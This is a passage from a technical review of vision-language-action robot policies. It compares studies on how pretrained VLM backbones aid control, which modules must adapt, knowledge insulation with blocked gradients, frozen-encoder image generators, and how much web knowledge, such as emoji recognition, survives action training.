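Lin, Huang and colleagues found similar gaps with Qwen3-VL-4B. A random start lowered success from 45.8% to 19.4% on SimplerEnv and from 49.5% to 20.3% on RoboCasa, a set of 24 household tasks for a simulated humanoid. On Libero-10, which has less varied scenes, success fell from 92.4% to 66.6%. The gaps stayed above 20 points when the researchers replaced the small head with a diffusion action expert.

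These comparisons show what the pretrained weights add to these particular architectures. They don't include a smaller network designed to learn from robot data alone, which might do better than a network with billions of weights and no pretraining.

### Question answering and control

Zhang and colleagues found that VLMs with higher average scores on public question-answering tests tended to make better policies on only one of three benchmarks. The correlation between a VLM's score and its policy's success was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-10. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv, with 60.4% success.

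The sample is small, with only nine models, and the SimplerEnv scores are noisy. Each score comes from 96 attempts, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points, and all nine policies scored between 44.8% and 60.4%. The question-answering scores are also rough, because PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 had results on fewer tests and the researchers scaled their scores down to compensate. Given these data, a strong positive link outside Calvin is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. Even on Calvin, the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between the Qwen models and the other three. Within the Qwen series, the 2-billion-weight model scored highest, ahead of the 30-billion-weight one.

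Developers have also tried to prepare VLMs for robotics by training them on questions about robot scenes, such as where to place an object or how far apart two objects are. Zhang and colleagues tested seven backbones with extra training of this general kind, one of which also learned to generate images and depth maps. The training improved the skills it targeted. For example, one dataset improved a model's pointing by about 20%. But all seven policies completed slightly fewer tasks on Calvin than policies built on the original VLMs, by 0.01 to 0.18 tasks.

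Lin, Huang and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen3-VL-4B on one of seven kinds of data at a time, built a policy from each resulting model, and found that the effect depended on the benchmark. With the small action head, all seven kinds raised scores on Libero-10, by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points, but lowered them on SimplerEnv, by up to 8.0 points. On RoboCasa, the changes ranged from −2.0 to +0.9 points. Training on locating objects helped most reliably, and with a diffusion action expert it raised scores on all three benchmarks.

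### Which modules have to change

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the backbone need to adapt by freezing either the vision encoder or the word embeddings (the table that gives each text token its initial vector) and training everything else. These are the results on Calvin.

| Backbone | Everything trained | Vision encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.856 | 2.855 | 3.849 |
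| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.057 | 2.823 | 3.874 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.506 | 0.495 | 3.485 |

Freezing the vision encoder also roughly halved the Qwen policies' success rates on SimplerEnv and cut PaliGemma-1's from 55.3% to 13.3%. A shortage of trainable weights can't explain the drop. With its vision encoder frozen, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model still has 7.6 billion weights to train, by the researchers' count, yet it did worse than the fully trained 3-billion-weight model. Raising the image resolution from 224 to 768 pixels a side made the drop from freezing slightly larger.

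For PaliGemma-1, freezing the pretrained vision encoder was worse than not pretraining. The policy completed 0.495 tasks with the encoder frozen, compared with 1.129 when the whole network was trained from random weights. The encoder is still valuable as a starting point, since the policy completed 3.506 tasks with full training.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision is the main bottleneck and that language matters less, but their test of language is weaker than their test of vision. Freezing the word embeddings leaves all the language model's layers free to change, so the result shows only that the vectors for ordinary words can stay as they are. Freezing also shows which parts must adapt, not which parts carry the benefit of pretraining. One could measure a module's contribution to that benefit by resetting only that module to random weights and training the rest from their pretrained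 values, but the study resets only whole networks.

### Simulated images or the wrong features

The vision encoder might need to change simply because simulated tabletops may look too different from the photographs VLMs mostly learn from. Alternatively, features that are good for answering questions may leave out information a robot needs to move precisely, even when the images are photographs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-4B and the real camera images in BridgeV2. They converted the recorded movements into tokens and trained the VLM to predict them as if they were answers to questions. In one version they trained only the language model, and in the other they trained the vision encoder as well. They then built a policy from each version and measured its success on SimplerEnv.

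| Earlier training on action tokens | Policy with frozen vision encoder | Policy with trained vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Language model only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

Training the language model on action data made almost no difference, but letting the same data update the vision encoder raised the later policy's score by 18.1 points, with the encoder frozen during policy training. The images in that data were real, so the encoder must have learned something other than how to interpret simulated images. The researchers conclude that question answering and movement require different visual features.

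The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the action labels from that of the images, though. BridgeV2 shows a robot arm from particular camera positions, and an encoder might improve just by adapting to those scenes. Training the encoder on captions for the same images, then freezing it, would test this. The earlier training also had little effect on a policy whose encoder could still change, adding 3.1 points, or three more successes in 96 attempts.

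### How much to reshape the backbone first

Zhang and colleagues' policies suffered when the vision encoder changed too little, but Lin, Huang and colleagues found that a backbone can also change too much before action training begins. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same preparatory data. On Libero-10, the policy built directly on Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded 92.4% of the time. Preparing the VLM with object-location data raised this to 95.6% with LoRA and lowered it to 90.5% with full fine-tuning. On RoboCasa, the success rate was 49.5% without preparation, 50.4% with LoRA and 45.0% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also did worse than LoRA with the two other VLMs they tried.

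They then varied the size of the change directly. After LoRA training, they added the learned correction $\Delta W$ to the original weights $W_0$ at different strengths:

$$W_\lambda = W_0 + \lambda\, \Delta W$$

Success on Libero-10 rose from 92.4% with no change in this direction ($\lambda = 0$) to 95.6% at $\lambda = 1$, then fell to 92.7% at double the change ($\lambda = 2$).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the warning about excessive change applies to the preparation stage. In their main experiments, Lin, Huang and colleagues let the backbone adapt afterwards, during action training. When they froze it, success on Libero-10 fell to 1.0% with the small head and 43.8% with the diffusion expert, so they also found that unadapted features are inadequate. Their LoRA setting left the last quarter of the vision encoder's layers fully trainable. Both studies found that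 heavy training on questions prepares a model poorly for control.

Results differ on whether it helps to train the VLM to predict action tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-VL-4B this way and saw a small gain or none, provided the encoder could still change later. Lin, Huang and colleagues did something similar with the same VLM, and success fell from 92.4% to 88.8% on Libero-10 and from 49.5% to 43.1% on RoboCasa. The difference is probably due to the data. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens from BridgeV2, the dataset on which their policy later trained, while Lin, Huang and colleagues used a broad mixture of recordings from different robots.

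Another experiment by Lin, Huang and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained the VLM with an action head on AgiBot, a collection of recordings from two-armed robots that resemble the RoboCasa humanoid. This time full fine-tuning helped, raising success on RoboCasa from 49.5% to 52.0%. LoRA still did better, at 54.0%, and using LoRA to train first on questions about robot scenes and then on AgiBot did best, at 55.2%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to full fine-tuning. In the question-answering experiments, for instance, both methods used the same learning rate, and full fine-tuning often needs a lower one.

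*Beyond Data Scaling* found that freezing parts of the backbone helped during broad robot pretraining, an intermediate stage on a large mixture of data. Freezing the vision encoder in this stage raised later success on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of Libero, from 78.9% to 81.3%. Freezing the lower half of the language model as well raised it to 82.6%. This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because the freezing took place before the final training on the task. Together, the studies suggest letting the backbone change freely when it is trained on the target robot's actions and limiting its changes when it is trained on anything else.

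### Knowledge insulation

Training on action data through a new action expert can also damage the backbone. The robotics company Physical Intelligence encountered this problem with π0, which joins a 3-billion-weight VLM to an action expert of 300 million randomly initialised weights. When told to put a spoon in a container, the robot might pick up a piece of rubbish instead. Driess and colleagues at the company proposed a remedy in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*.

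An action expert of this type learns by flow matching. It receives a mixture $\tau a + (1-\tau)\omega$ of a recorded chunk of movements $a$ and random noise $\omega$, and learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to produce a movement in a few steps.

The expert draws on the backbone through attention. At each layer, it compares its queries $Q_a$ with the backbone's keys $K_b$ and uses the resulting weights to average the backbone's values $V_b$. In ordinary training, gradients from the expert's errors flow back through the keys and values and change the backbone. Because the expert starts from random weights, this can distort the backbone's features, much as a random head does in the linear theory. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) suggests that these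 gradients interfere with language processing and that the policy then relies on other correlations in the data, such as what robots usually pick up in similar scenes.

Freezing the backbone would prevent the damage, but the frozen features worked so poorly for control that performance dropped to 0%. The company's solution has three parts.

The first is to block the expert's gradients with a stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$. It passes its input through unchanged when the network computes an output, but has a derivative of zero when the network learns. The expert's attention becomes

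$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

where $P_{aa}$ and $P_{ab}$ are the attention weights on the expert's own values and on the backbone's. The expert computes $P_{ab}$ from $Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^\top$. It can still read everything in the backbone but can no longer change it.

The backbone must then learn about movement some other way, so the second part is to train it to predict the same actions as discrete tokens. A method called FAST compresses each chunk of movements into a short sequence of tokens, much as image formats compress photographs. The backbone learns to predict these tokens through its pretrained output layer. An attention mask keeps the expert from attending to them, since they encode the actions it is learning to predict. The robot does not generate the tokens when it runs.

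Third, the developers mix in image captions, questions about images and descriptions of what a robot should do next. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log p(y_{j+1} \mid y_{\le j}) + \lVert \omega - a - f(\tau a + (1-\tau)\omega) \rVert^2$$

with $f$ the expert's prediction. The first term covers both text and action tokens and trains the backbone. The second trains only the expert.

On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. The extra outputs add about 20% to the computation used in training, so most of the saving remains. An older model that predicts only FAST tokens, with no action expert, learned just as quickly, so the faster learning seems to come mainly from the tokens and not from blocking the gradients. The action expert makes the robot move faster, since the robot took twice as long to clear the table with the token-only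 model.

On a task of putting items in a drawer in an unfamiliar room, the model trained with blocked gradients did better than the same model trained without the block (p = 0.049) and followed instructions more reliably. The evidence was weaker for shirt folding (p = 0.083). In tests with objects missing from the robot data, Physical Intelligence found that web data improved generalisation most, but blocking the gradients also helped considerably when there was no web data. With web data, a model without the block could also follow language well, so adding web data and blocking gradients partly substitute for each other.

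### When blocking gradients costs performance

When the researchers blocked the expert's gradients in the original experiments, the backbone still learned from action tokens unless it was frozen. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* separates the two choices by training policies with and without action tokens, and with and without the block. All versions kept some training on images and text. The table gives average progress through simulated driving routes and robot tasks. In it, π0.5 is a reimplementation of Physical Intelligence's later model, and MolmoAct2 is an open robot model.

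| Test | Tokens, gradients blocked | Tokens, gradients allowed | No tokens, gradients blocked | No tokens, gradients allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Manipulation, π0.5 | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Manipulation, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Without tokens, blocking the gradients made the results much worse, because nothing then trained the backbone on the movements to predict. More surprisingly, blocking the gradients also made the results worse when the tokens were present. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller differences, such as 22.0% against 24.3%, may be due to chance.

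*Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result for another robot model. Training with tokens, web data and the expert's gradients gave 57.0% average progress on five tasks, compared with 31.9% when the developers blocked the gradients. The blocked version's expert also ended training with a higher error, which suggests that the backbone did not supply all the information the expert needed. Removing the block partway through training raised progress to 49.6%.

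These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that developers should insulate the backbone. Part of the difference may come from the order of training. In the driving study, when the VLM trained alone on action tokens and other data for 100,000 steps before the expert joined, blocking made almost no difference (64.8% against 64.6%). By then the backbone may already have learned most of what the expert needed. The amount of robot data could also matter. The manipulation policies based on π0.5 learned mostly from a 350-hour dataset, while Physical Intelligence's published model had more than 10,000 hours. The studies also measured different things. Physical Intelligence's strongest evidence concerns following instructions in real rooms, while the driving study ran entirely in simulation.

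Another option is to train the action expert before connecting it to the backbone, so that it starts out less random. *APT* (2026) does this and finds that policies generalise better to new instructions. The benefit appeared with three ways of connecting the expert to the VLM, although it was smaller with the design used by π0. In the driving study, when the policy also had tokens, a version of this approach reduced the advantage of letting gradients reach the backbone from 10.3 points to 2.8. This is consistent with the expert's random start being part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the gradients had been harming the backbone, because letting them through was better in both cases.

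The value of the tokens is also uncertain. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues) compared 89 robot policies and found no statistically significant benefit from action tokens. FAST tokens reduced success on unfamiliar tasks. The tokens probably added little because the continuous actions were already training the backbone in these policies. The manipulation results above fit this explanation, since the best version of each model had no tokens and let gradients from the continuous actions reach the backbone.

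Images paired with text were much more useful. Adding them improved success on unfamiliar tasks and under changed lighting or textures, but did not significantly affect familiar tasks in familiar conditions. The linear theory predicts roughly this pattern for knowledge that the robot data don't cover.

### Image generators built on a frozen encoder

In image generation, a frozen pretrained encoder can work very well. Most modern image generators use diffusion, which learns to turn noise into data, usually on a compressed code called a latent instead of on pixels. An encoder produces the latent and a decoder converts it back into an image. The standard encoder learns only to reconstruct images. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a frozen encoder that had already learned to represent images for other purposes, usually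 Meta's DINOv2, and trained a new decoder to recover the pixels. The diffusion model still starts from random weights, so it benefits from pretraining only through the latent space it learns in.

At first this made the images much worse. A standard diffusion model's FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, rose from 7.13 with the usual encoder to 23.08 with DINOv2. The paper traces the problem to the size of the new latents, which have 768 numbers for each of 256 image patches.

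One requirement is that the diffusion model be wide enough. Its training target contains random noise in every dimension, so a model whose internal width $d$ is smaller than the $n$ numbers per patch must lose some of it. For a model trained on a single image, Zheng and colleagues prove that the error cannot fall below

$$\frac{n-d}{n}$$

For a model with a width of 384 and patches of 768 numbers each, this gives 0.50, and the measured error was 0.52. Doubling the number of layers didn't help, but widening the model to 768 reduced the error to 0.024.

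The large model that scored 23.08 was already wide enough. Its main problem was the amount of noise in training. When a latent has many dimensions, the same level of noise hides less of the image, so the researchers shifted training towards higher levels:

$$t' = \frac{\alpha t}{1 + (\alpha - 1)t}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{256 \times 768}{4096}} \approx 6.9$$

Here $t$ is the fraction of noise in the mixture, so a latent that would have been 50% noise becomes about 87% noise. This change alone improved FID from 23.08 to 4.81. Training the decoder on slightly noisy latents, so that it could tolerate the diffusion model's small errors, lowered it further to 4.28.

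The resulting model trained 47 times faster than a diffusion model of the same size that used the standard latents. With an additional wide output module and longer training, FID reached 1.51, or 1.13 with guidance, a common adjustment during image generation. The extra module can't explain the improvement by itself, because it made results worse with the standard encoder. The number of dimensions can't explain it either, because raw pixels cut into patches of 768 numbers gave an FID of 51.09 with the ordinary diffusion model, compared with 4.28 for DINOv2 latents of the same size. The organisation that the encoder learned in pretraining evidently makes the data easier to model.

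Because the encoder never changes, its latents keep everything it represented before. A linear probe identified the correct ImageNet class from DINOv2's features 84.5% of the time, compared with about 8% from the standard encoder's. DINOv2's features also retained enough detail for slightly better reconstructions. Any unwanted associations in the features would remain too, but these experiments measured only image quality and class information.

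The contrast with robots may come from the capacity of the new layers. Zheng and colleagues trained a large decoder and a large diffusion model on top of the frozen encoder, whereas Zhang and colleagues' action head has only a few million weights. In Lin, Huang and colleagues' frozen-backbone test, replacing such a head with a diffusion expert raised success on Libero-10 from 1.0% to 43.8%, so the features contained some of the information needed for control, but it was difficult to extract. With the more powerful head alone, the policy still fell far short of the 91.8% it reached when the backbone could change.

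## How much pretrained knowledge survives training on actions

Training on actions makes a backbone useful for control, but it can also remove knowledge the developer wanted from the VLM. Ordinary robot tasks are a poor test of this loss, because the demonstrations usually include every object the robot needs to recognise. A better test requires knowledge that the VLM learned from the web and that the robot data do not teach.

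### Emojis as a test of web knowledge

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, built such a test, called GrinningFace. A simulated robot arm picks up a cube and places it on one of three cards, each printed with a different emoji. The instruction describes the correct emoji in words. Emojis are common on the web, but fewer than 5% of the emoji concepts appear in the task descriptions of Open X-Embodiment, the large collection of robot recordings on which the researchers trained their policies. The movement is much the same whichever card is correct, so a policy can learn how to move from those recordings but not which card to choose.

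The researchers fine-tuned each policy on 500 demonstrations with 100 emojis and tested it on 100 other emojis. They first checked that the backbone VLM, PaliGemma, could recognise the test emojis. It described three emojis at a time, and in 89% of trials its description of the target was the closest of the three to the target's official label. The instructions used PaliGemma's own descriptions, and the researchers dropped any emoji it described wrongly. If a policy fails on the remaining emojis, it is therefore very unlikely to be because PaliGemma never learned them.

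To separate clumsiness from ignorance, they split the success rate into two factors:

$$\text{overall success} = \text{execution success} \times \text{recognition success}$$

Execution success is the share of attempts in which the cube ends up on any card. Recognition success is the share of those attempts in which the card is the right one. Over five evaluation runs of 100 attempts each, the baseline policy averaged 93.6% for execution and 45.2% for recognition on the test emojis, so its overall success was

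$$0.936 \times 0.452 \approx 0.42$$

Perfect movement would raise the policy's success rate only to 45%, while perfect recognition would raise it to 94%. A policy that moved as well as this one but chose cards at random would succeed about 31% of the time.

The baseline therefore did only somewhat better than chance in simulation. If it recognised some emojis and guessed the rest, its recognition rate of 45.2% would mean that it actually recognised about 18% of them. The same correction lowers the VLM's 89% to about 84%. Even the 18% may overstate what the policy inherited, since fine-tuning on one heart or smiling face could help it identify another. Recognition was 71.8% on emojis that appeared in the demonstrations, so the policy had learned to choose cards by their pictures but had trouble with pictures it had not trained on.

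### Results on a real robot

The baseline has a design similar to π0 and trains in two stages, first for 80,000 steps on Open X-Embodiment and then on the emoji demonstrations. The researchers compared it with four alternatives that change the first stage:

- One policy skipped the first stage, so the VLM's weights stayed frozen until the emoji demonstrations.
- Another trained on pictures of emojis alongside the robot data, which is a form of co-training.
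- A third predicted discretised actions, using bins like those of RT-2 and OpenVLA.
- The last also predicted latent actions, which are learned codes that summarise a movement at a higher level than motor commands.

In the simpler real-robot task, the arm had to move over the named emoji and close its gripper. Each policy made 30 attempts with test emojis.

| Policy | Reached any card | Chose the right card |
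|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30/30 | 11/30 |
| VLM frozen until the final stage | 28/30 | 20/28 |
| Co-training | 30/30 | 26/30 |
| Discretised actions | 30/30 | 10/30 |
| Latent actions | 30/30 | 24/30 |

With three cards on the table, as in the simulation, a robot choosing at random would pick the right one about 10 times in 30. The baseline picked it 11 times, which is indistinguishable from chance, but 30 attempts are too few to rule out a modest ability, such as the 45% measured in simulation. The policy with discretised actions did no better than the baseline. The other three policies clearly beat chance, but the differences between them are too small to rank them.

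Co-training has the highest score, but it is the weakest evidence that knowledge survived. Recognition improved when the extra pictures showed printed emojis on the robot's own table and the policy had to name them, but not when the pictures showed plain emoji symbols. If the pictures of the table included the test emojis, the policy could have learned them from this later data instead of relying on its starting weights. The lack of improvement from plain symbols also suggests that the baseline's difficulty lay partly in reading emojis from cards in a robot scene.

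The poor emoji result for discretised actions shows only that switching to action tokens is not enough to preserve pretrained knowledge. This is consistent with the knowledge-insulation recipe, which also trains the backbone on action tokens but adds blocked gradients and web data, and uses a more compact encoding.

### The cost of leaving the VLM alone

Two methods gave more than 90% recognition in simulation. One fine-tuned the untouched VLM on the emoji task with LoRA, and the other used LoRA in both stages. But both needed about 20,000 fine-tuning steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement, while the baseline needed 2,000 to 5,000. The researchers doubt that either method would extend to complex skills, although they did not test a harder task.

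Most of the damage seems to happen in the first stage. When the researchers started from the fully trained baseline and protected the backbone only during emoji training, recognition improved slightly, whether they used LoRA or trained the action expert alone. Training the action expert alone also fitted the familiar emojis poorly. These results agree with the finding from *Beyond Data Scaling* that freezing parts of the backbone helps during broad robot training.

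The first stage, broad robot training, also changes the model's attention in a useful way. In the original VLM, the words describing the emoji had only weak, scattered attention to the correct card. After the first stage, their attention concentrated on the gripper, the cube and the cards, which probably explains the faster fine-tuning. Developers would like to keep this adaptation without losing the model's knowledge of emojis.

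### What changes inside the backbone

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of OpenVLA, an open robot model, with those of PrismaticVLM, the VLM it was built from. They showed both models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether the object was visible, and recorded the activations at the word for the object. They plotted the activations using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as points on a plane. PrismaticVLM's activations formed a separate cluster for each object, while OpenVLA's overlapped.

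A t-SNE plot is only suggestive, because t-SNE distorts distances and a classifier might still separate points that overlap in the plot. The researchers also found that OpenVLA's attention spread over the background instead of focusing on the named object. However, they compared OpenVLA with Qwen2.5-VL, which isn't the VLM it was built on, so some of the difference may come from the choice of VLM.

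Their behavioural test, a set of tasks called VL-Think, is more direct. The robot is told to put a carrot on the board that shows, for example, a yield sign or an odd number. The VLM sees the same scenes and answers questions in text about whether that board is present and where it is. The last column gives the results for OpenVLA after further training with the researchers' proposed alignment method.

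| Domain | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Odd or even numbers | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% | 30% |

Text answers and carrot placements are different measures, so the size of each drop is approximate. But the robot makes the same movement in every domain and its colour score was unchanged, so clumsiness is unlikely to explain the losses elsewhere. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA lost knowledge about things missing from its robot data, and kept colour because colour cues are useful for control and implicitly present in robot datasets.

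A deep network uses most of the same weights for traffic signs and kitchen scenes, so training on one can disturb its response to the other, whereas the linear model would predict no change for anything missing from the new data. Another possible explanation, from Kumar and colleagues' work on distortion, is that the features for traffic signs changed little while the layers that use them adapted to robot scenes.

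Other work has found that action training can degrade the representation of depth. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compares a VLM with a robot policy that differs from it only in action training, and finds that depth is harder to decode from the policy's late layers. According to *MAPS* (2025), the developers of the robot model ReVLA traced its poor generalisation to a similar problem in the vision encoder. After action training, the encoder's features gave nearly uniform depth maps. Their remedy moves the encoder's weights partway back towards the pretrained values.

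### Alignment with a visual teacher

The alignment method in *Don't Blind Your VLA* adds a second term to the training loss. A separate vision network, the teacher, stays frozen and produces a feature vector $z_j$ for each of $k$ image patches. A fixed projection $P$ converts the policy's own middle-layer activation $h_j$ for that patch to the same size. Training then rewards similarity between the two:

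$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\big(P(h_j),\, z_j\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The projection has to stay fixed. When the researchers let it train, average success fell from 61% to 54% on the semantic tests, which involve new objects and reworded instructions. They attribute the drop to the projection learning to imitate the teacher by itself, which lowers the loss without improving the policy's features.

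One study fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 demonstrations, with and without an alignment term, and tested both versions under 13 kinds of change. Alignment raised average success in 12 of them. For example, success rose from 49% to 61% with unfamiliar objects and from 74% to 83% with reworded instructions. Freezing the vision encoder instead gave success rates between 1% and 5%, in line with the earlier evidence that the encoder has to adapt.

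They also trained a linear probe to name the object in photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 79.9% on OpenVLA's features before this fine-tuning, 77.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.1% after fine-tuning with alignment. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore removed little of the object information the probe could find, beyond whatever OpenVLA's earlier robot training had already removed.

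Alignment can also give the policy visual knowledge that PrismaticVLM never had, so it would be misleading to call all of the improvement recovery. The teacher, C-RADIOv3, is a different network, and its features scored 87.3% on the same probe. This would explain why the aligned policy beat PrismaticVLM on colour. The losses on traffic signs, arrows and weather icons still remained, and the researchers suspect that their demonstrations were too few and too uniform to restore knowledge of these symbols.

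*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compares the policy's activations with those of the original VLM. Its method kept the activations for text at a similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same geometry. A linear probe also predicted the correct action better from this policy's activations than from those of any other method compared. At least in this case, staying close to the VLM's language representation did not prevent the backbone from encoding actions.

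### Frozen copies, protected layers and captions

Another way to preserve pretrained features is to keep an unchanged copy of them. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy features from two vision encoders, one frozen and one that adapts during training. OpenVLA already has two encoders, so the paper freezes one of them. This change alone raised OpenVLA's average success on four simulated tasks from 35.0% to 55.6%.

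The method combines the frozen encoder with two other changes. One is writing each movement as a string of ordinary digits, so the policy can reuse what the language model learned about numbers. The other is co-training on image descriptions and questions about spatial relations, which make up half of each batch.

| Version of OpenVLA | Familiar scenes | Altered scenes | "Pick can", original wording | "Pick can", reworded |
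|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0% | 52.4% | 36.7% | 12.1% |
| Digit strings and co-training | 78.2% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 62.5% |
| The same plus a frozen encoder | 78.5% | 76.6% | 90.3% | 84.5% |

Once the other two changes were in place, the frozen encoder added almost nothing in familiar scenes but helped when the scene or the wording changed. Oddly, the original OpenVLA did better in altered scenes than in familiar ones, so the two columns may not measure difficulty on the same scale. On a real robot, the full combination raised success at picking up a carrot from 32% to 60% and at picking up a knife from 36% to 64%, with 25 attempts each. It also increased the time per prediction from 1.53 to 2.30 seconds.

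*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) keeps a frozen copy of the entire VLM and trains a second copy on actions. The second copy can attend to the frozen copy's activations at every layer. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the backbone, the success rate on SimplerEnv rose from 52.5% to 58.4%. The combined model's extra size probably does not explain the gain, because an ordinary policy built on the 7-billion-weight version of the same VLM reached only 44.8%.

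Protecting the early layers has much smaller drawbacks. In *Beyond Data Scaling*, freezing them improved results on LIBERO-Plus and also on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Success on RoboTwin 2.0 rose from 77.1% with full training to 79.3% with the vision encoder frozen, and to 80.5% with the lower half of the language model frozen as well.

The developers also mixed other data into the broad robot training and added half the usual text-prediction loss to the action loss:

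$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

Detailed image captions worked best, raising later success on LIBERO-Plus from 75.0% to 82.6%. Questions about object locations and spatial relations also helped, but a mixture of all the sources did no better than captions alone. Even adding text-only conversations unrelated to images or robots gave better results than training on robot data alone. This is hard to explain if co-training only teaches the policy about objects, but it is consistent with the extra data helping to preserve the pretrained representation. The text may also act as a general regulariser that reduces overfitting.

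These gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the backbones, benchmarks and baselines all differ. Grover and colleagues' improvement looks largest partly because their baseline was so weak. Also, most of the tests measure robustness, and a policy can be more robust without containing more knowledge about the world. The emoji task is narrower, but it measures knowledge more directly.

### When a policy does not use what it encodes

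Yu and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after action training. They describe this as overwriting the features needed for answering questions, but a score near zero means that the network had mostly stopped giving usable answers. A network that had lost all its visual knowledge and still answered yes or no should get about half the questions right. Qwen3-VL-4B may have lost visual knowledge as well, but this score can't show whether it did.

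Mixing in an equal amount of question-answering data did not prevent a steep fall in scores. Other studies found that co-training helped, but they measured robot behaviour, which need not change along with those scores. A policy might lose the ability to describe a picture but still use the relevant features to move, or it might answer questions correctly but not use the answers when it acts.

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko et al., 2026) has robots answer questions with actions instead of text. It converts 1,720 questions from VLM benchmarks into choices between two pictures, and the robot answers by placing a cube on one of them. Each question appears twice with the pictures swapped, so a robot that always picks the left side gets half of them right. Seven robot models did well on simple concepts but fell further behind the VLMs they were built on in categories that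 need richer knowledge. Models co-trained on visual questions tended to do better, but they also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that co-training was the reason.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from each layer's activations. The answer was easiest to recover from the middle layers and harder to recover from the upper ones. In some cases the information was present even though the robot chose the wrong picture, so some errors arise after the backbone has encoded the relevant information. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a distinction that the policy never makes. A linear probe can also miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

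Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Encoded but Not in Control* that a policy can encode which object an instruction names and still usually go for another. They took simulated scenes in which policies had learned to pick up a particular object and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. π0.5 went for the old object in 86.5% of attempts and the newly named one in 13.0%, compared with 96.5% and 1.3% for GR00T N1.7. On a real robot, both policies also went mostly for the old object. Yet linear probes could accurately recover the new target from the policies' activations.

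The policies still responded somewhat to language. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the same tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. But the policies had learned to associate each scene with one target, and they usually followed that association instead of the new instruction.

This is strong evidence that a policy can encode information without acting on it, but the information came from the instruction. Finding the word "milk" in the activations after the instruction mentions milk does not show that the policy remembers anything from the web. The explanation also doesn't fit GrinningFace well. Its demonstrations combined emojis at random and varied their positions, so no scene had a usual target. The baseline still chose familiar emojis correctly most of the time, so it was evidently following the instruction. Either the policy had lost its knowledge of unfamiliar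 emojis or it could no longer connect that knowledge to the cards.

### Recovery after fine-tuning

If knowledge is only dormant, retraining should restore it faster than the network first learned it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) applies this test to robot skills. The researchers trained π0 on a series of tasks, with almost no examples from earlier tasks, until its performance on the earlier ones dropped. After the backbone had learned a later task, they retrained it on the task before. It regained its former peak in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps, while a small policy without pretraining needed 33% to 187%.

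π0 had evidently retained something from learning the skill. The comparison with the small policy is a loose control for pretraining, because the two also differ in size and architecture. Some of the speed may come from general practice with the same robot, since the later tasks resembled the earlier ones. The experiment also concerns skills that π0 learned from demonstrations, not knowledge from the web.

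GrinningFace indirectly tests whether web knowledge survives robot training. After broad robot training, the baseline model was trained on 100 emojis. If the model had kept its knowledge of emojis but wasn't using it, this training might be expected to restore recognition of other emojis too, but that stayed at 45%. Training on 100 emojis may have been too narrow to reactivate the rest, and full fine-tuning could also have caused further forgetting. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the knowledge was intact and easy to recover.

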